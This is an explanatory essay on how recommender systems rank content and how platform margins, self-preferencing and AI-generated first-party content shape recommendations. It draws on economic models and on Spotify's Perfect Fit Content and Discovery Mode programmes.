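# When platforms generate the content they recommend: margins, self-preferencing and the alignment of recommender objectives

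## How recommenders rank content, and what changes when the platform owns it

A recommender is the system that chooses and orders the items a user sees on a digital platform, such as songs on a streaming service, posts in a social media feed or products in an online shop. Most of these items are third-party content, which comes from record labels, studios, publishers, sellers or individual creators, and platforms usually pay for it or share revenue with its suppliers. Platforms also offer first-party content, which they own, produce, commission or, more recently, generate with their own AI models. When both kinds compete for the same place in a list, the choice between them affects the platform's costs, and the most profitable item may not be the one that serves the user best.

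### From catalogue to ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes the sequence that many modern recommenders follow. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A more careful model scores each candidate, and the system selects those with the highest scores. Many systems then compare the items with one another and reorder them so that one topic or source does not fill the list.

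The scores are based on predictions of what the user will do, made from past behaviour. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, explain the two most common methods. Collaborative filtering looks for people with similar tastes. If Anna and Ben both like songs x and y, and Anna also likes z, the system recommends z to Ben. Content-based filtering compares the items, so someone who plays one Adele song gets another. With both methods, the user's reaction becomes data for the next round of recommendations.

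X, formerly Twitter, offers a rare view of how a working recommender scores posts. In August 2026 the company added its model settings and ranking details to the code it publishes, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, traces a single request. The system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, and for each one the model predicts about sixty things the user might do, such as liking it, replying, or reporting it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, adds up the results, makes some adjustments and sorts the posts. It keeps fifty, and 35 of those appear on the user's screen. X's own summary of a May 2026 release also describes the score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

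The weights in the August code are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a particular user will like a post and a 2% chance that they will reply. The like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the reply adds 0.10, for a total of 0.15. A 0.05% chance that the same user will report the post subtracts 0.117, leaving 0.033. These weights may change, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of an earlier release that platforms adjust such weights frequently.

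### Proxies, and what alignment would mean

The quantity that a recommender is built to maximise is its ranking objective. On X it is a sum of likes, replies and seconds of viewing, each of which is a proxy: a measurable signal that stands in for what the user values. Proxies carry real information, and some carry more than others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) treats an explicit like as better evidence than a click, and gives simple cases where engagement and value come apart. People reply to a post because it angers them, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch a video out of temptation. (A study of 715 X users, which Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes, found this sort of drift in practice.)

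Proxies also tend to get less accurate with use, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Stray and colleagues compare them to school tests, which measure learning less well once teachers teach to the test. Engineers can add other signals, such as survey responses about whether a post was worth people's time. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes the usual process for such a change, in which a team names an outcome it cares about, turns it into a metric, and adjusts the ranking to raise that metric. The metric can still fail to measure the outcome the team intended.

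User welfare here means how well off users are by their own considered judgement. A ranking objective is aligned with user welfare to the extent that sorting by it gives the order users would choose on reflection. This standard is demanding, partly because people do not always have settled preferences. Fletcher and her co-authors point out that recommendations can reshape tastes, which leaves open whether the system should serve the preferences users have now or those they develop later.

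Economists often use a narrower measure, consumer surplus, which is the value a user gets from a product beyond the price paid. A person who would pay 15 a month for a music service and pays 11 has a surplus of 4. Under a flat subscription, worse recommendations reduce the amount that person would be willing to pay, so the surplus shrinks while the bill stays the same. However, someone who willingly pays for a habit they regret has a sizable surplus by this measure but may be no better off.

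A recommender's objective can fail users in two ways. The platform may intend to serve users but measure their interests badly, which is the proxy problem, or it may also have another aim. AI researchers use "alignment" for systems that carry out the intentions of their designers and their users, but with a commercial recommender those intentions can differ. Better prediction helps with bad measurement, but it doesn't remove the second aim and may only help the platform pursue it more precisely.

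### Adding the platform's margin

The second aim of interest here is margin: what the platform keeps from a recommendation after paying for the content. A simple way to write a ranking that takes account of it is

score = V + w × M

where V is the predicted value of the item to the user, M is the margin, and w is the weight the platform puts on margin. At w = 0 the ranking depends on predicted user value alone. At w = 1, a unit of margin counts for as much as a unit of value to the user.

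For example, a subscription music service might choose between two tracks. The third-party track has a predicted value of 1.00, and the service pays the rights holder a royalty of 0.40 per play. The first-party track has a value of 0.90 and no royalty. The subscription fee is the same whichever track plays, so the margins differ by exactly the royalty. The first-party track scores higher when w is above 0.25, because 0.40 × w then exceeds the 0.10 of value that the listener loses. In general, the threshold is the gap in user value divided by the gap in cost. At w = 0.5, the first-party track would score higher with any value above 0.80.

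Most of the platform's gain from the switch is a loss to others. The platform saves 0.40, the rights holder receives 0.40 less, and the listener loses 0.10. If these amounts are in the same monetary unit and the tracks already exist, the switch causes a net loss of 0.10, which falls on the listener.

A platform whose users can leave has a reason to keep w low. Suppose each unit of user value brings in k units of future revenue, because satisfied subscribers stay. A platform that cares only about profit will then rank by k × V + M, which gives the same order as the formula above with w = 1/k. In the example, it plays the better track only if k is greater than 4. So self-interest protects users only partly, and least where they have nowhere else to go or cannot tell that the recommendations have got worse. This protection also depends on whether the platform can measure k. According to Stray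 and colleagues, subscription services need to maximise retention, yet current recommenders struggle with long-term outcomes.

Spotify, the audio streaming service, says on its public page about recommendations that it puts listener satisfaction first, but that an item's cost to the company, or how easily the company can earn money from it, sometimes plays a part. Spotify thus confirms that cost can affect recommendations, but doesn't say how much. According to Stray and colleagues, direct optimisation for profit is most developed in online shopping. A platform can also favour higher-margin content without a margin term in the ranking score. Editors can fill a playlist with cheaper tracks, or a team can judge each design change partly by its effect on costs. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a step on X that rearranges posts after ranking so that advertisements appear beside suitable content.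 It is therefore best to read w as a description of how a platform behaves, whether or not it appears in the code.

Steering means ordering items so that users consume more of what is better for the platform, whether or not the platform owns it. If the cheaper track in the example belonged to another label and carried a royalty of 0.10, the platform would still gain by playing it, and the threshold would rise only to 0.33. Fletcher and her co-authors mention hotel booking sites that invite hotels to give up a larger share of revenue in return for a higher ranking. Self-preferencing is the narrower practice of giving first-party items more prominence than comparable third-party items. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, a report for the Norwegian competition authority, call it one form of strategic bias, though arguably the most visible.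 A first-party item that ranks first because users like it more is a good recommendation, not a case of self-preferencing.

Feedback makes the two hard to tell apart afterwards. If the platform briefly promotes its own track, the extra plays become data that can raise the track's predicted value from 0.90 to above 1.00. The platform can then set w back to zero and the track will stay on top. Fletcher and colleagues warn that misconduct of this kind may leave no trace in the system's current operation. But a temporary boost can also have an innocent purpose. Collaborative filtering tends to under-recommend new items because they have no history, so recommenders often deliberately give them some exposure. X's code, for instance, can move one little-seen post towards the middle of the feed. A temporary boost for a new first-party item is therefore weak evidence of steering unless new third-party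 items don't get one.

### How the platform pays

The example assumed a royalty on every play. Airapetian's student thesis, *Search, Quality, and Subscription Platforms*, builds a formal model on the same assumption. In the model, subscribers pay a fixed fee and each stream costs the platform money, so the platform has a reason to steer them towards cheaper streams. Many contracts work differently, which changes the incentive.

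| How the platform pays for third-party content | Cost of one more third-party play | Direct saving when a first-party item takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Per-use royalty | The royalty | The whole royalty |
| Revenue pool | None in total; the play changes who gets what | Depends on whether first-party streams count in the division |
| Fixed licence fee | None during the licence | None now; perhaps a lower fee, or no renewal, later |
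| Share of advertising revenue | The supplier's share | That share, if the first-party item attracts similar advertising |
| Nothing | None | None |

Under a revenue pool, a service sets aside a fixed share of its revenue and divides it among rights holders by their share of streams. Let revenue be 100 and the pool 70, and let first-party content take 10% of streams. If the platform's own streams count in the division, outside rights holders receive 90% of the pool, or 63, and the platform saves 7. If those streams don't count, outside rights holders receive the full 70 and the platform saves nothing. In that case, the platform's music still takes plays from particular artists, but the money goes to other artists, whose rate per stream rises by about 11%. The two tracks in the earlier example would then have the same margin, so no value of w would put the worse one first.

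Even then, a service can still have a motive to favour its own music. If listeners already spend a tenth of their time on that music when the contract comes up for renewal, the service has a better outside option (what it would get if negotiations failed) and can press for a pool smaller than 70. The same reasoning applies to fixed licence fees.

Real services mix these arrangements. Spotify's annual report for 2025 says that music royalties on subscriptions are generally the greater of a percentage of revenue and an amount per user. Some agreements for the free, advertising-funded tier set a minimum per stream. Audiobook royalties are generally based on consumption, Spotify pays a fixed fee for certain content, and podcast publishers in its advertising network mostly receive a share of revenue. An extra hour of listening by a subscriber can therefore raise Spotify's royalty costs if it goes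 to an audiobook but leave them unchanged if it goes to songs.

Some terms have the opposite effect. If a service has promised a large label a minimum payment, plays up to that minimum cost it nothing extra, and Fletcher and her co-authors expect this to favour major-label music over independent music at the margin. On a social network that pays nothing for most posts, replacing them with first-party content saves no royalties. A platform that fills such a feed with its own material must have another reason, such as increasing viewing time or depending less on creators.

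### Four kinds of first-party content

Platforms buy some first-party content cheaply. An outside musician records a track for a one-off fee or a reduced rate, and the platform places it beside ordinary releases. They produce other content, such as a streaming service's original series, and spend heavily on it before anyone watches. Spotify's report describes multi-year commitments and part-payment before delivery for podcasts of this type. Each extra viewing then costs almost nothing, but the item has to please a large audience to earn back its budget. In retail, the equivalent is branded content, which means goods the platform sells under its own label, often from outside manufacturers. Each unit costs something to make, and the platform compares its retail margin with the commission it would earn on another seller's product.

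Generated content comes from the platform's own AI models. Each item can cost little, and the platform may not have to pay an outside rights holder per use. The larger change may be how closely supply can fit demand. A platform with a fixed catalogue can steer listeners to its own content only where it already owns a near substitute, while one that generates content can make the substitute, even for a single listener. That narrows the gap in user value. If the generated track in the example were worth 0.98 to this listener instead of 0.90, a w of just over 0.05 would be enough to put it first. At 1.05, it would deserve first place at any w, and the listener would gain. But V is itself a prediction built on proxies. A recommender picks from things that people made for their own reasons, whereas a generator tuned to the score can produce a much larger supply of items that score well but please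 less, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Generation also costs money. Each item uses computing power, and an item made for one person cannot spread that cost over a million plays. Musicians, studios and publishers may also claim payment for the works on which the model was trained, and a settlement could impose a charge per use, which would bring back something close to a royalty. If computing cost 0.05 per play and training data 0.10, the cost advantage in the original example would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, and the weight on margin needed to rank the worse track first would rise from 0.25 to 0.40.

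## What economic models predict when some content costs the platform less

The weight a profit-seeking platform gives to margin depends on how it pays suppliers, what it can charge users, and whether users notice when recommendations get worse. Economists have modelled all three factors, and in most of their models cheaper content gives the platform a reason to steer users toward it. But the harm often falls on suppliers, and users sometimes end up slightly better off.

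### Royalties per play

*Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018), a working paper published in a journal in 2022, models a subscription service with no competitors. Two suppliers, A and B, charge the service a royalty on each play, while subscribers pay a flat fee. Each subscriber has an ideal mix of the two catalogues, such as 30% A and 70% B, and all ideal mixes are equally common. A subscriber values the ideal mix at v. Any other mix lowers that value by t times the square of its gap from the ideal, so t measures how much subscribers dislike a mismatch. Subscribers know how strongly the service favours one supplier, and in the basic model they play whatever it recommends.

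Suppose A is cheaper. Every play that moves from B to A saves the service the difference between the two royalties. However, subscribers will leave unless the fee falls by as much as the lean costs them. If the service shifts each subscriber's mix towards A by a share b, it has to cut the fee by t × b². For a small lean the cut is tiny and the saving is larger, but as the lean grows the cut catches up. Profit is highest at

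b = d / (d + 2t)

where d is the difference between the royalties.

With v = 10, t = 4 and royalties of 2 for A and 4 for the other content, the lean is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, so a subscriber who wants 30% A gets 50%, and anyone who wants more than 80% A gets only A. The fee falls from 10 to 9.84 and the average royalty bill from 3 to 2.64, so profit per subscriber rises from 7 to 7.20.

Subscribers don't lose in this example. At a fee of 10 they had no surplus, because the service charged them everything the music was worth to them. After the change most still have none, and those who mainly wanted A gain a little, because the fee cut more than makes up for the lean. Suppliers lose 0.36 per subscriber, while the service gains 0.20 and subscribers gain 0.02 on average. The remaining 0.14 is lost because people hear a mix they like less. These results depend on subscribers knowing about the lean.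 If they didn't, the service could steer them and leave the fee at 10.

Search limits the lean further. If a subscriber can assemble the ideal mix with effort worth 0.04, the service has to keep the subscriber's loss from its recommendations below 0.04, which halves the lean to 0.1. Personal pricing increases the lean to as much as 0.25, because the service can set a separate fee for each subscriber, and leaves subscribers with no surplus.

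### The threat of steering

The analysis so far treats royalties as fixed, but suppliers set them knowing how the service will react. If the service always plays the ideal mix, a supplier that raises its rate loses no plays. Both suppliers then charge the maximum royalty, which Bourreau and Gaudin set at v, and the service earns nothing.

A service that steers changes this calculation. At equal rates each supplier has half the plays. A small increase earns more on that half, but it also loses plays, and the two effects cancel out when the royalty equals t. In the example royalties fall from 10 to 4 and the service earns 6 per subscriber. (If t is larger than v, subscribers mind the lean so much that the threat is empty and royalties stay at the cap.)

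Both suppliers now charge the same, so the service has no reason to favor either one, and every subscriber gets the ideal mix. An auditor who compared recommendations with tastes would find nothing wrong, even though the service's ability to steer recommendations has moved 6 per subscriber from the suppliers to the service.

Bourreau and Gaudin take their main real-world example from Pandora, an American online radio company. In 2014 Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, accepted lower royalty rates from Pandora in return for more plays. Pandora also ran experiments playing some labels' recordings more or less often, and found very little effect on how long people listened. That suggests a low t, although listening time is a proxy and might miss a milder loss of enjoyment.

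### When the service owns one of the suppliers

Bourreau and Gaudin then let the service merge with A, so that A's music becomes first-party content with no royalty. B no longer faces a rival that sets its own rate, so it accepts fewer plays in exchange for a higher royalty, which rises from 4 to 8 in the example. The service responds with a lean of 0.5, so anyone who wanted at least half first-party music hears only first-party music.

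After the merger, the subscription fee falls from 10 to 9. The merged company earns 8, the same as the service and A earned together before the merger. Self-preferencing hurts the outside supplier, B, the most, halving its profit from 2 to 1. Subscribers gain 0.33 on average because the lower fee outweighs the worse mix of content. Total surplus falls by 0.67.

A merger is profitable only when v is below 2t, meaning that subscribers are sensitive to biased recommendations. The platform's threat to steer subscribers elsewhere is then weak and independent suppliers can charge a lot, so the platform can hold costs down better by owning one of them. With t = 8 and v still at 10, the merged company earns about 6.9, compared with a combined 6 for the two separate firms.

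### Fixed fees and the next negotiation

*Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) points out that the waste from steering gives both the platform and the third-party supplier a reason to drop per-play royalties. If the platform pays a lump sum instead, an extra third-party play costs it nothing, and the two firms can share the value that steering would have destroyed. Netflix, for example, licenses outside series and films for fixed fees.

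If the parties deal only once, the platform's incentive to steer users disappears. By the time it recommends anything, it has already paid the supplier and collected subscription fees, so it earns the same whatever people watch. Many outcomes are possible in theory, but honest recommendations are the most profitable because users who expect a good match pay more.

Drugov and Jeon add a second period. Users don't know whether the first-party or the third-party catalogue suits them better, but the platform does, and they learn from its recommendations. What they learn carries over to the second period, when the platform negotiates a new licence and sets a new price. First-period recommendations can therefore raise second-period profit through both the licence and the price.

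One effect works through the outside option. If the licensing talks fail, the platform has only its own content to sell, and users will pay more for that content if they believe it suits them. This stronger fallback lowers the licence fee, so the effect always favours first-party content. The other effect works through perceived surplus, the value that users expect from the full service. They expect more if they think they are well matched with the better catalogue, so this effect favours whichever catalogue is better on average, even if it belongs to someone else. The platform's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on perceived surplus, and the outside option gets the remaining weight.

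Take a platform whose own content is the best match for 40% of users. At a bargaining power of 0.7, the formula in Drugov and Jeon's second proposition gives a lean of

(1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.16

so the platform sends 56% of users to its own content. At 0.9 a different branch of the formula applies, and the lean is 0.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.6), or about −0.05. Only 35% go to first-party content, which is a bias towards the third party.

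| Platform's bargaining power | Users it sends to first-party content (40% would be right) | Do users follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | No |
| 0.7 | 56% | Yes |
| 0.83 | 40% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 35% | Yes |
| 1.0 | 28% | Yes |

At 0.7, the two effects balance. One unit of value is the difference between a perfect match and the worst possible one. If only first-party content were available, users the platform had sent to it would expect 0.50 more from it than other users would. With both catalogues on offer, they expect 0.21 less than other users, because they think they belong with the weaker one. The weighted amounts, 0.3 × 0.50 and 0.7 × 0.21, are both about 0.15, so the platform gains nothing by favouring first-party content more or less than it already does.

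Users in this model can't see how far the platform leans toward its own content, but they can work it out, and they ignore recommendations that are too unreliable. When first-party content suits only a minority of users, here 40%, they follow recommendations to it only if the platform's bargaining power is at least 1 / (2 − 0.4) = 0.625. At that threshold, the platform sends 80% of users to its own content, and half of them would be better off elsewhere. Below it, everyone watches the third-party catalogue whatever the platform recommends. Bargaining power values of 0.7 and 0.9 are both above the threshold.

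The platform would be better off if it could promise not to steer. At a bargaining power of 0.7, it misdirects 16% of users, and the average loss across all users is about 0.026. Because users anticipate this, they pay less in the first period, and both the platform and its supplier earn less. But a promise has no effect when users cannot check it. *Product Recommendation and Self-Preferencing* (Kim, 2025) takes a different approach and similarly finds that a platform with its own products sometimes misleads its users, and that they sometimes leave.

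The prediction that a stronger negotiator favours its own content less is surprising, and it may not hold under other assumptions. Drugov and Jeon assume a single outside supplier and a platform that can charge users everything they expect to gain. The second assumption also leaves users with zero surplus on average whether or not the platform steers them, so the model is more useful for studying misdirected viewing than consumer surplus.

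### When a recommending platform starts to produce

These models take the quality of content as given. *Recommenders' Originals* (Aridor and Goncalves, 2022) examines what happens to quality when a platform that recommends content also starts producing it. Aridor's doctoral thesis, *The Social Network Mixtape* (2022), contains a full version of the model.

An independent producer decides how much to invest in its content, and then the platform decides how much to invest in its own. Each firm's investment sets the probability that a user will like its content. Achieving a probability of q costs q², so content that a user is certain to like costs 1. The two firms divide subscription revenue according to what people watch, and the independent producer also earns money elsewhere, for instance from cinemas or concerts. Users know how much each firm has invested, and they follow a recommendation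 only if they expect it to be at least as good for them as their own best guess.

Even under that condition, the platform can steer much of the viewing towards its own film. Suppose the independent film has an 80% chance of being good and the platform's has a 50% chance. An honest recommender that always picked the better film, and chose at random when they were equally good, would give the independent film 65% of the viewing. The profit-maximising recommender gives it 30%, because it recommends the platform's film in every tie and in a quarter of the cases where the independent film is better. Users then watch something good 80% of the time, the same as if they had ignored the recommendations and always chosen the independent film, compared with 90% under honest recommendations.

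The effect on investment depends on how much the producer earns elsewhere. The table shows the probability that users watch something they like, which is proportional to consumer welfare in this model. The values come from solving the equations in Aridor's thesis for a platform whose potential revenue is 0.5, half the cost of a guaranteed hit.

| Producer's potential income elsewhere | Platform does not produce | Platform produces and steers | Platform produces, ranking is unbiased |
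|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

In the top row, the producer depends on the platform, and the platform forecloses it, or shuts it out. The platform invests 0.25, as much as it would if it were the only producer, and recommends only its own content. The producer is left with its small income elsewhere and cuts its investment to 0.05. Users have twice as many films to choose from but are worse off than if the platform had never entered. A platform can do this kind of damage without being indispensable to its suppliers, according to a 2023 analysis by Motta that Garcia Pires and colleagues review.

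In the bottom row, the producer would invest heavily anyway because of its other income. Its share of viewing on the platform equals its lead in quality, so it invests even more to protect that lead, and users gain from the platform's entry.

One remedy is to separate production from recommendation or to require an unbiased ranking, which has the same effect in this model. With content held fixed, this can only help users, but it also weakens competition. An extra percentage point of quality gains the independent producer a full percentage point of viewing when the platform steers, but only half a point under an unbiased ranking. The remedy therefore helps in the first two rows but does harm in the third, where the effect of lower investment outweighs that of better recommendations.

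The thesis and the published article differ on when separation helps. According to the article's abstract, separation brings gains if the platform's revenue potential is large enough and significant losses if it is not. In the thesis, Aridor also finds a loss from separation where the platform is very large compared with the producer's other markets, because a platform trying to foreclose the producer has to make very good content. That loss can be small. With a revenue potential of 1.9 and other income of 0.1, users like what they watch 95% of the time under steering and about 94% without it. Both versions support remedies aimed at particular platforms over a general ban. In *Gatekeepers and Self Preferencing*, Decarolis and Li (2026) observe that measures against self-preferencing have sometimes made it worse. Their model starts from a French case about Google's advertising technology.

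### Creators' reasons to invest in quality

A platform can weaken the incentive to make good content without producing anything itself. *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) models two music labels that sell albums directly and also license their music to a streaming platform. Each label's royalty matches its album price. The label with better music charges more, so the platform steers listeners towards the other one.

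Suppose that each listener would pay 3 more for the better label's music, and that a complete mismatch in taste is as bad for a listener as paying 100 more. If the platform doesn't steer listeners, the better label charges 101 and earns 51, while the other charges 99 and earns 49. The platform's best response is to shift 1.5% of the market's listening to the cheaper label. Both labels then charge 100 and earn 50. The better label earns nothing extra from its higher quality, so if quality costs money, neither label will pay for it.

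This is the opposite of the bottom row in the table above. In Aridor and Goncalves's model, better content wins plays that the platform is trying to keep. In Gambato and Sandrini's model, the platform steers users away from better content because it commands a higher price, so steering works like a tax on quality. Which model fits a given service probably depends on whether its contracts give better content a higher rate per play or only a larger share of the same revenue.

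The platform can steer listeners only so far, because they can buy albums directly if its recommendations are too biased, and the better label can withdraw its music. The label's threat to withdraw is stronger when more listeners already know the label. A label that every listener knows gains no new audience from the platform, so it will not accept any steering, while one that listeners can discover only through the platform will accept almost any amount. Steering should therefore hurt good but little-known artists most. When the threat to withdraw does restrain the platform, labels invest as much as they would without streaming, which is still less than they would on a platform that didn't steer.

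### What changes when the platform can generate content

In most recent economic models of generative AI, creators are the ones who use it. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), creators decide whether to disclose that they used AI, and the platform sets the rules on disclosure and detection. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, lets creators generate content at no cost and finds that the platform can lose from this. The AI's output doesn't match the distribution of users' tastes, so some genres have too much content and others too little. If users divide evenly between two genres but 80% of the content belongs to one, Chaimanowong's formula gives about 5% less engagement than an even split of content would (with audience and content weighted equally). The platform can then raise its own profit by paying creators of scarce content.

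*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that runs its own content generator. The quality of the generated content depends on how much good work human creators make and agree to share, and users divide their attention in proportion to quality. In return for sharing, the platform offers creators a portion of what the generated content earns. Minor creators agree for a small portion, but a creator who accounts for much of the total quality holds back, because sharing strengthens a competitor.

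In Keinan and Ben-Porat's simulations, a more efficient generator makes creators willing to share for less, yet the slice that is most profitable for the platform to pay them goes up. This is because creators who earn too little make less, and Keinan and Ben-Porat assume that human work brings users to the platform. With the simulations' cost and traffic settings, an approximate rule in the paper gives a slice of 30% for a fairly efficient generator and 44% for one that is two and a half times as efficient. By contrast, Luo, Manzoor and Yang (2025) found, according to Chaimanowong's summary, that a platform which adapts an AI model for its users earns most when it pays creators nothing.

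The platform in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model does not choose a ranking, so the model cannot show whether the platform would steer users. The rest of this discussion extends the older models to generated content. These extensions are inferences that do not appear in the original papers.

The change in marginal cost has only a small effect on the lean. First-party plays are already free in Bourreau and Gaudin's merged company. If each one instead cost 0.5 in computing power, the lean in the example would fall from 0.50 to 0.47. Generated content that closely imitates what it replaces has a bigger effect, because it lowers t. If t fell from 4 to 1, the lean would stay at 0.50, but the waste from worse mixes would shrink from 0.67 to 0.17 per subscriber. Steering would then be fairly harmless to listeners but much worse for musicians, because the outside supplier's profit would fall from 1 to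 0.25.

Fixed costs matter more. If generation let the platform in Aridor's table reach any level of quality for a quarter of what the independent producer pays, the platform would make content that was certain to be a hit and recommend only its own content, whatever the producer earned elsewhere. All three rows would end in foreclosure, and users in each row would be better off than in any column of the table. That holds only if the platform invests in what users like and not merely in what raises clicks or viewing time.

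Generation also strengthens the platform's outside option, which can increase or reduce its incentive to steer users. In Drugov and Jeon's model with a bargaining power of 0.7, suppose better generated content raised the share of users whom first-party content suits best from 40% to 60%. The share whom the platform sends to first-party content would rise from 56% to 100%, and users would follow its recommendations. But if generated content could suit every taste, nobody would need persuading that first-party content was right for them. The platform would then gain little by steering users to improve its position in the next negotiation, because it could already offer its suppliers less.

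In Gambato and Sandrini's model, the platform has to close if either label leaves, because its whole appeal is the mix of the two catalogues. A platform that could generate a passable substitute for the missing catalogue would survive, so the better label's threat to withdraw would be much weaker. But a platform that generates content also bears the cost of flooding a genre, which individual creators in Chaimanowong's model ignore. It therefore has a reason to generate for neglected tastes first, where users have the most to gain and there are few outside suppliers to displace.

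## Spotify: commissioned background music and discounted royalties

Spotify has found two ways to pay less for some streams than for others. According to the music journalist Liz Pelly, it had an internal programme called Perfect Fit Content, under which it took background music from production companies at reduced royalty rates and put it on its own playlists. Under Discovery Mode, which Spotify advertises, an artist or label accepts a lower royalty on some streams in return for a better chance of being recommended. Spotify still pays an outside supplier under both programmes.

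### Perfect Fit Content

In 2012 Spotify studied its users and found that a growing number did not much mind which artist they heard. They wanted to press play and have something suitable in the background. The next year Spotify bought Tunigo, a company that made playlists for moods and activities, and Tunigo's staff became Spotify's first in-house playlist editors, as Pelly and the presenter recount in a podcast from KQED, a California public broadcaster.

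Perfect Fit Content supplied playlists of this kind. Production companies that already commissioned cheap stock music for advertisements and videos also commissioned tracks to suit particular Spotify playlists, such as lo-fi beats or ambient piano, and released them under invented artist names. Spotify paid a lower royalty on these tracks and gave them priority. The musicians mostly got a flat fee. Al-Sibai reports in *Spotify Employees Say It's Promoting Fake Artists to Reduce Royalty Payments* that one jazz player told Pelly a company had offered him a few hundred dollars up front for a track and would keep the rights to the recording. Some of his tracks later got millions of streams.

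The strongest evidence concerns who made the music. In 2022 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter matched streaming data against documents from STIM, a Swedish copyright organisation, and found twenty songwriters behind more than 500 artist names. One of the names was Ekfat, whose Spotify biography described a classically trained Icelandic beatmaker. The newspaper's technology editor told Pelly (2025, *“Mood Machine” probes the mysteries of the Spotify playlist*) that Ekfat was really three Swedish men. An Ekfat track on Spotify's official playlists had passed 4 million streams by the time she wrote. Most of Ekfat's tracks listed Firefly Entertainment as the label. Its founder was an old friend and former bandmate of the man who became Spotify's global head of music.

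None of this proves that Spotify paid less for the tracks or promoted them. A few prolific songwriters with many pseudonyms could have earned their places on merit, and a friendship doesn't prove there was a business deal. Pelly relied on former employees, internal records and company Slack messages for her account of the arrangement. Chorus.fm's *Spotify Filling Playlists with Ghost Artists to Minimize Royalty Costs* reproduces the passage from her Harper's Magazine article where she describes these sources.

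By 2023, more than 100 official playlists consisted almost entirely of Perfect Fit Content, according to a passage from Pelly's book quoted in Lopatto's *What Spotify took from us by giving us everything*. Al-Sibai, citing the Harper's article, puts the number at more than 150, out of several hundred playlists that the responsible team oversaw. KQED's presenter says hundreds of playlists were over 90% Perfect Fit Content, but may have confused these two numbers. The programme was most common in lo-fi hip-hop, jazz, ambient and classical music, and its playlists included Cocktail Jazz, Bossa Nova Dinner and Deep Focus. Deep Focus had over 4.5 million subscribers when The Fader published *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024).

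Most of what is known about the editors comes from former staff. Spotify presented the programme to them in 2017, after at least a year of trials. One former employee told Pelly that a new column soon appeared on the dashboard where editors followed plays, likes and skips. It showed how well each playlist did with "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". Managers first sent links and said there was no pressure to use them, then became more insistent. Another former employee objected that two people who normally wrote pop songs were replacing large numbers of artists. Spotify later brought in editors with fewer objections, and The Fader reports an allegation that it sidelined or replaced some who had resisted.

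Spotify denies that it encouraged staff to add these tracks and that its editors were unhappy with the programme, according to TechRadar's *Spotify has been filling your recommendations with fake artists*. Its earlier denials did not rule out buying tracks from production companies. When the first reports appeared in 2016, it rejected the label "fake artists" but said it had found a need for content and was looking for suppliers. In 2017 it called the claim that it made music itself "categorically untrue, full stop". MPR News' *Spotify is accused of creating fake artists* (2017) pointed out that nobody had agreed what a fake artist was.

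The motive is partly an inference. Pelly writes that "the thinking seemed to be" that Spotify needn't pay full royalties for music people only half heard, in a passage that Pixel Envy's *‘Ghosts’ of Spotify* quotes. The wording on the dashboard supports her, because it names margins as part of what made the music fit. But the published accounts don't give the size of the discount. Without it nobody outside can work out how much Spotify saved per stream, or how much worse a track would have to be before an editor who cared about both margin and listeners should have left it out. (Under a revenue pool, the saving also depends on how the contracts count these streams.)

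It is harder still to say whether listeners lost anything. Someone who wants quiet piano while working may be equally content with either track, and one commissioned for that purpose could even suit them better. MPR News quotes a commentator who thought it made some sense for Spotify to commission music for a sleep playlist, given its data on what people play. Lopatto complains that Pelly gives too little attention to users, who get an enormous library each month for less than the price of one CD in 1995. In *You choose the mood you seek* (2025), a former Spotify employee whom Pelly's book quotes describes neither Perfect Fit Content nor Discovery Mode as damaging enough in practice to resign over.

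On the other hand, the usual measurements would barely register a loss. Editors moved songs from small playlists to big ones if few people skipped them, and Pelly told KQED that some songs had low skip rates only because they were inoffensive in the background. Skipping is a poor proxy for dislike when people aren't paying attention. An editor could replace a better track with a cheaper one on such a playlist and see no change on the dashboard except in the column for Perfect Fit Content. Some listeners would also have minded the invented biographies, and might have followed a real musician they came across on the playlist, but skip rates don't measure those losses.

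### Discovery Mode

Spotify launched Discovery Mode in 2020. An artist's team or label selects songs to promote, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms that build personalised listening sessions. The signal makes a recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it. Spotify charges no upfront fee. It keeps 30% of the recording royalty when a selected song plays in certain parts of the app, according to *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*, a help page from the music distributor LANDR.

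Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists where the commission applies: Spotify Radio, Autoplay (which continues after an album or playlist ends) and the Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre Mixes. Spotify takes no commission on streams of the same songs elsewhere. Spotify says the tool works best for artists who already have some audience, and it requires at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs, which excludes the least-known musicians.

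The commission covers every stream of a selected song in those places, including streams the song would have had anyway. Suppose a song already gets 1,000 streams a month there. At 70% of the normal royalty, it needs about 1,430 streams to earn the same money, an increase of 43%. A smaller increase can still pay off if new listeners save the song and play it elsewhere at the full rate. But if a rival song is enrolled too, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both earn 30% less on the streams they already had.

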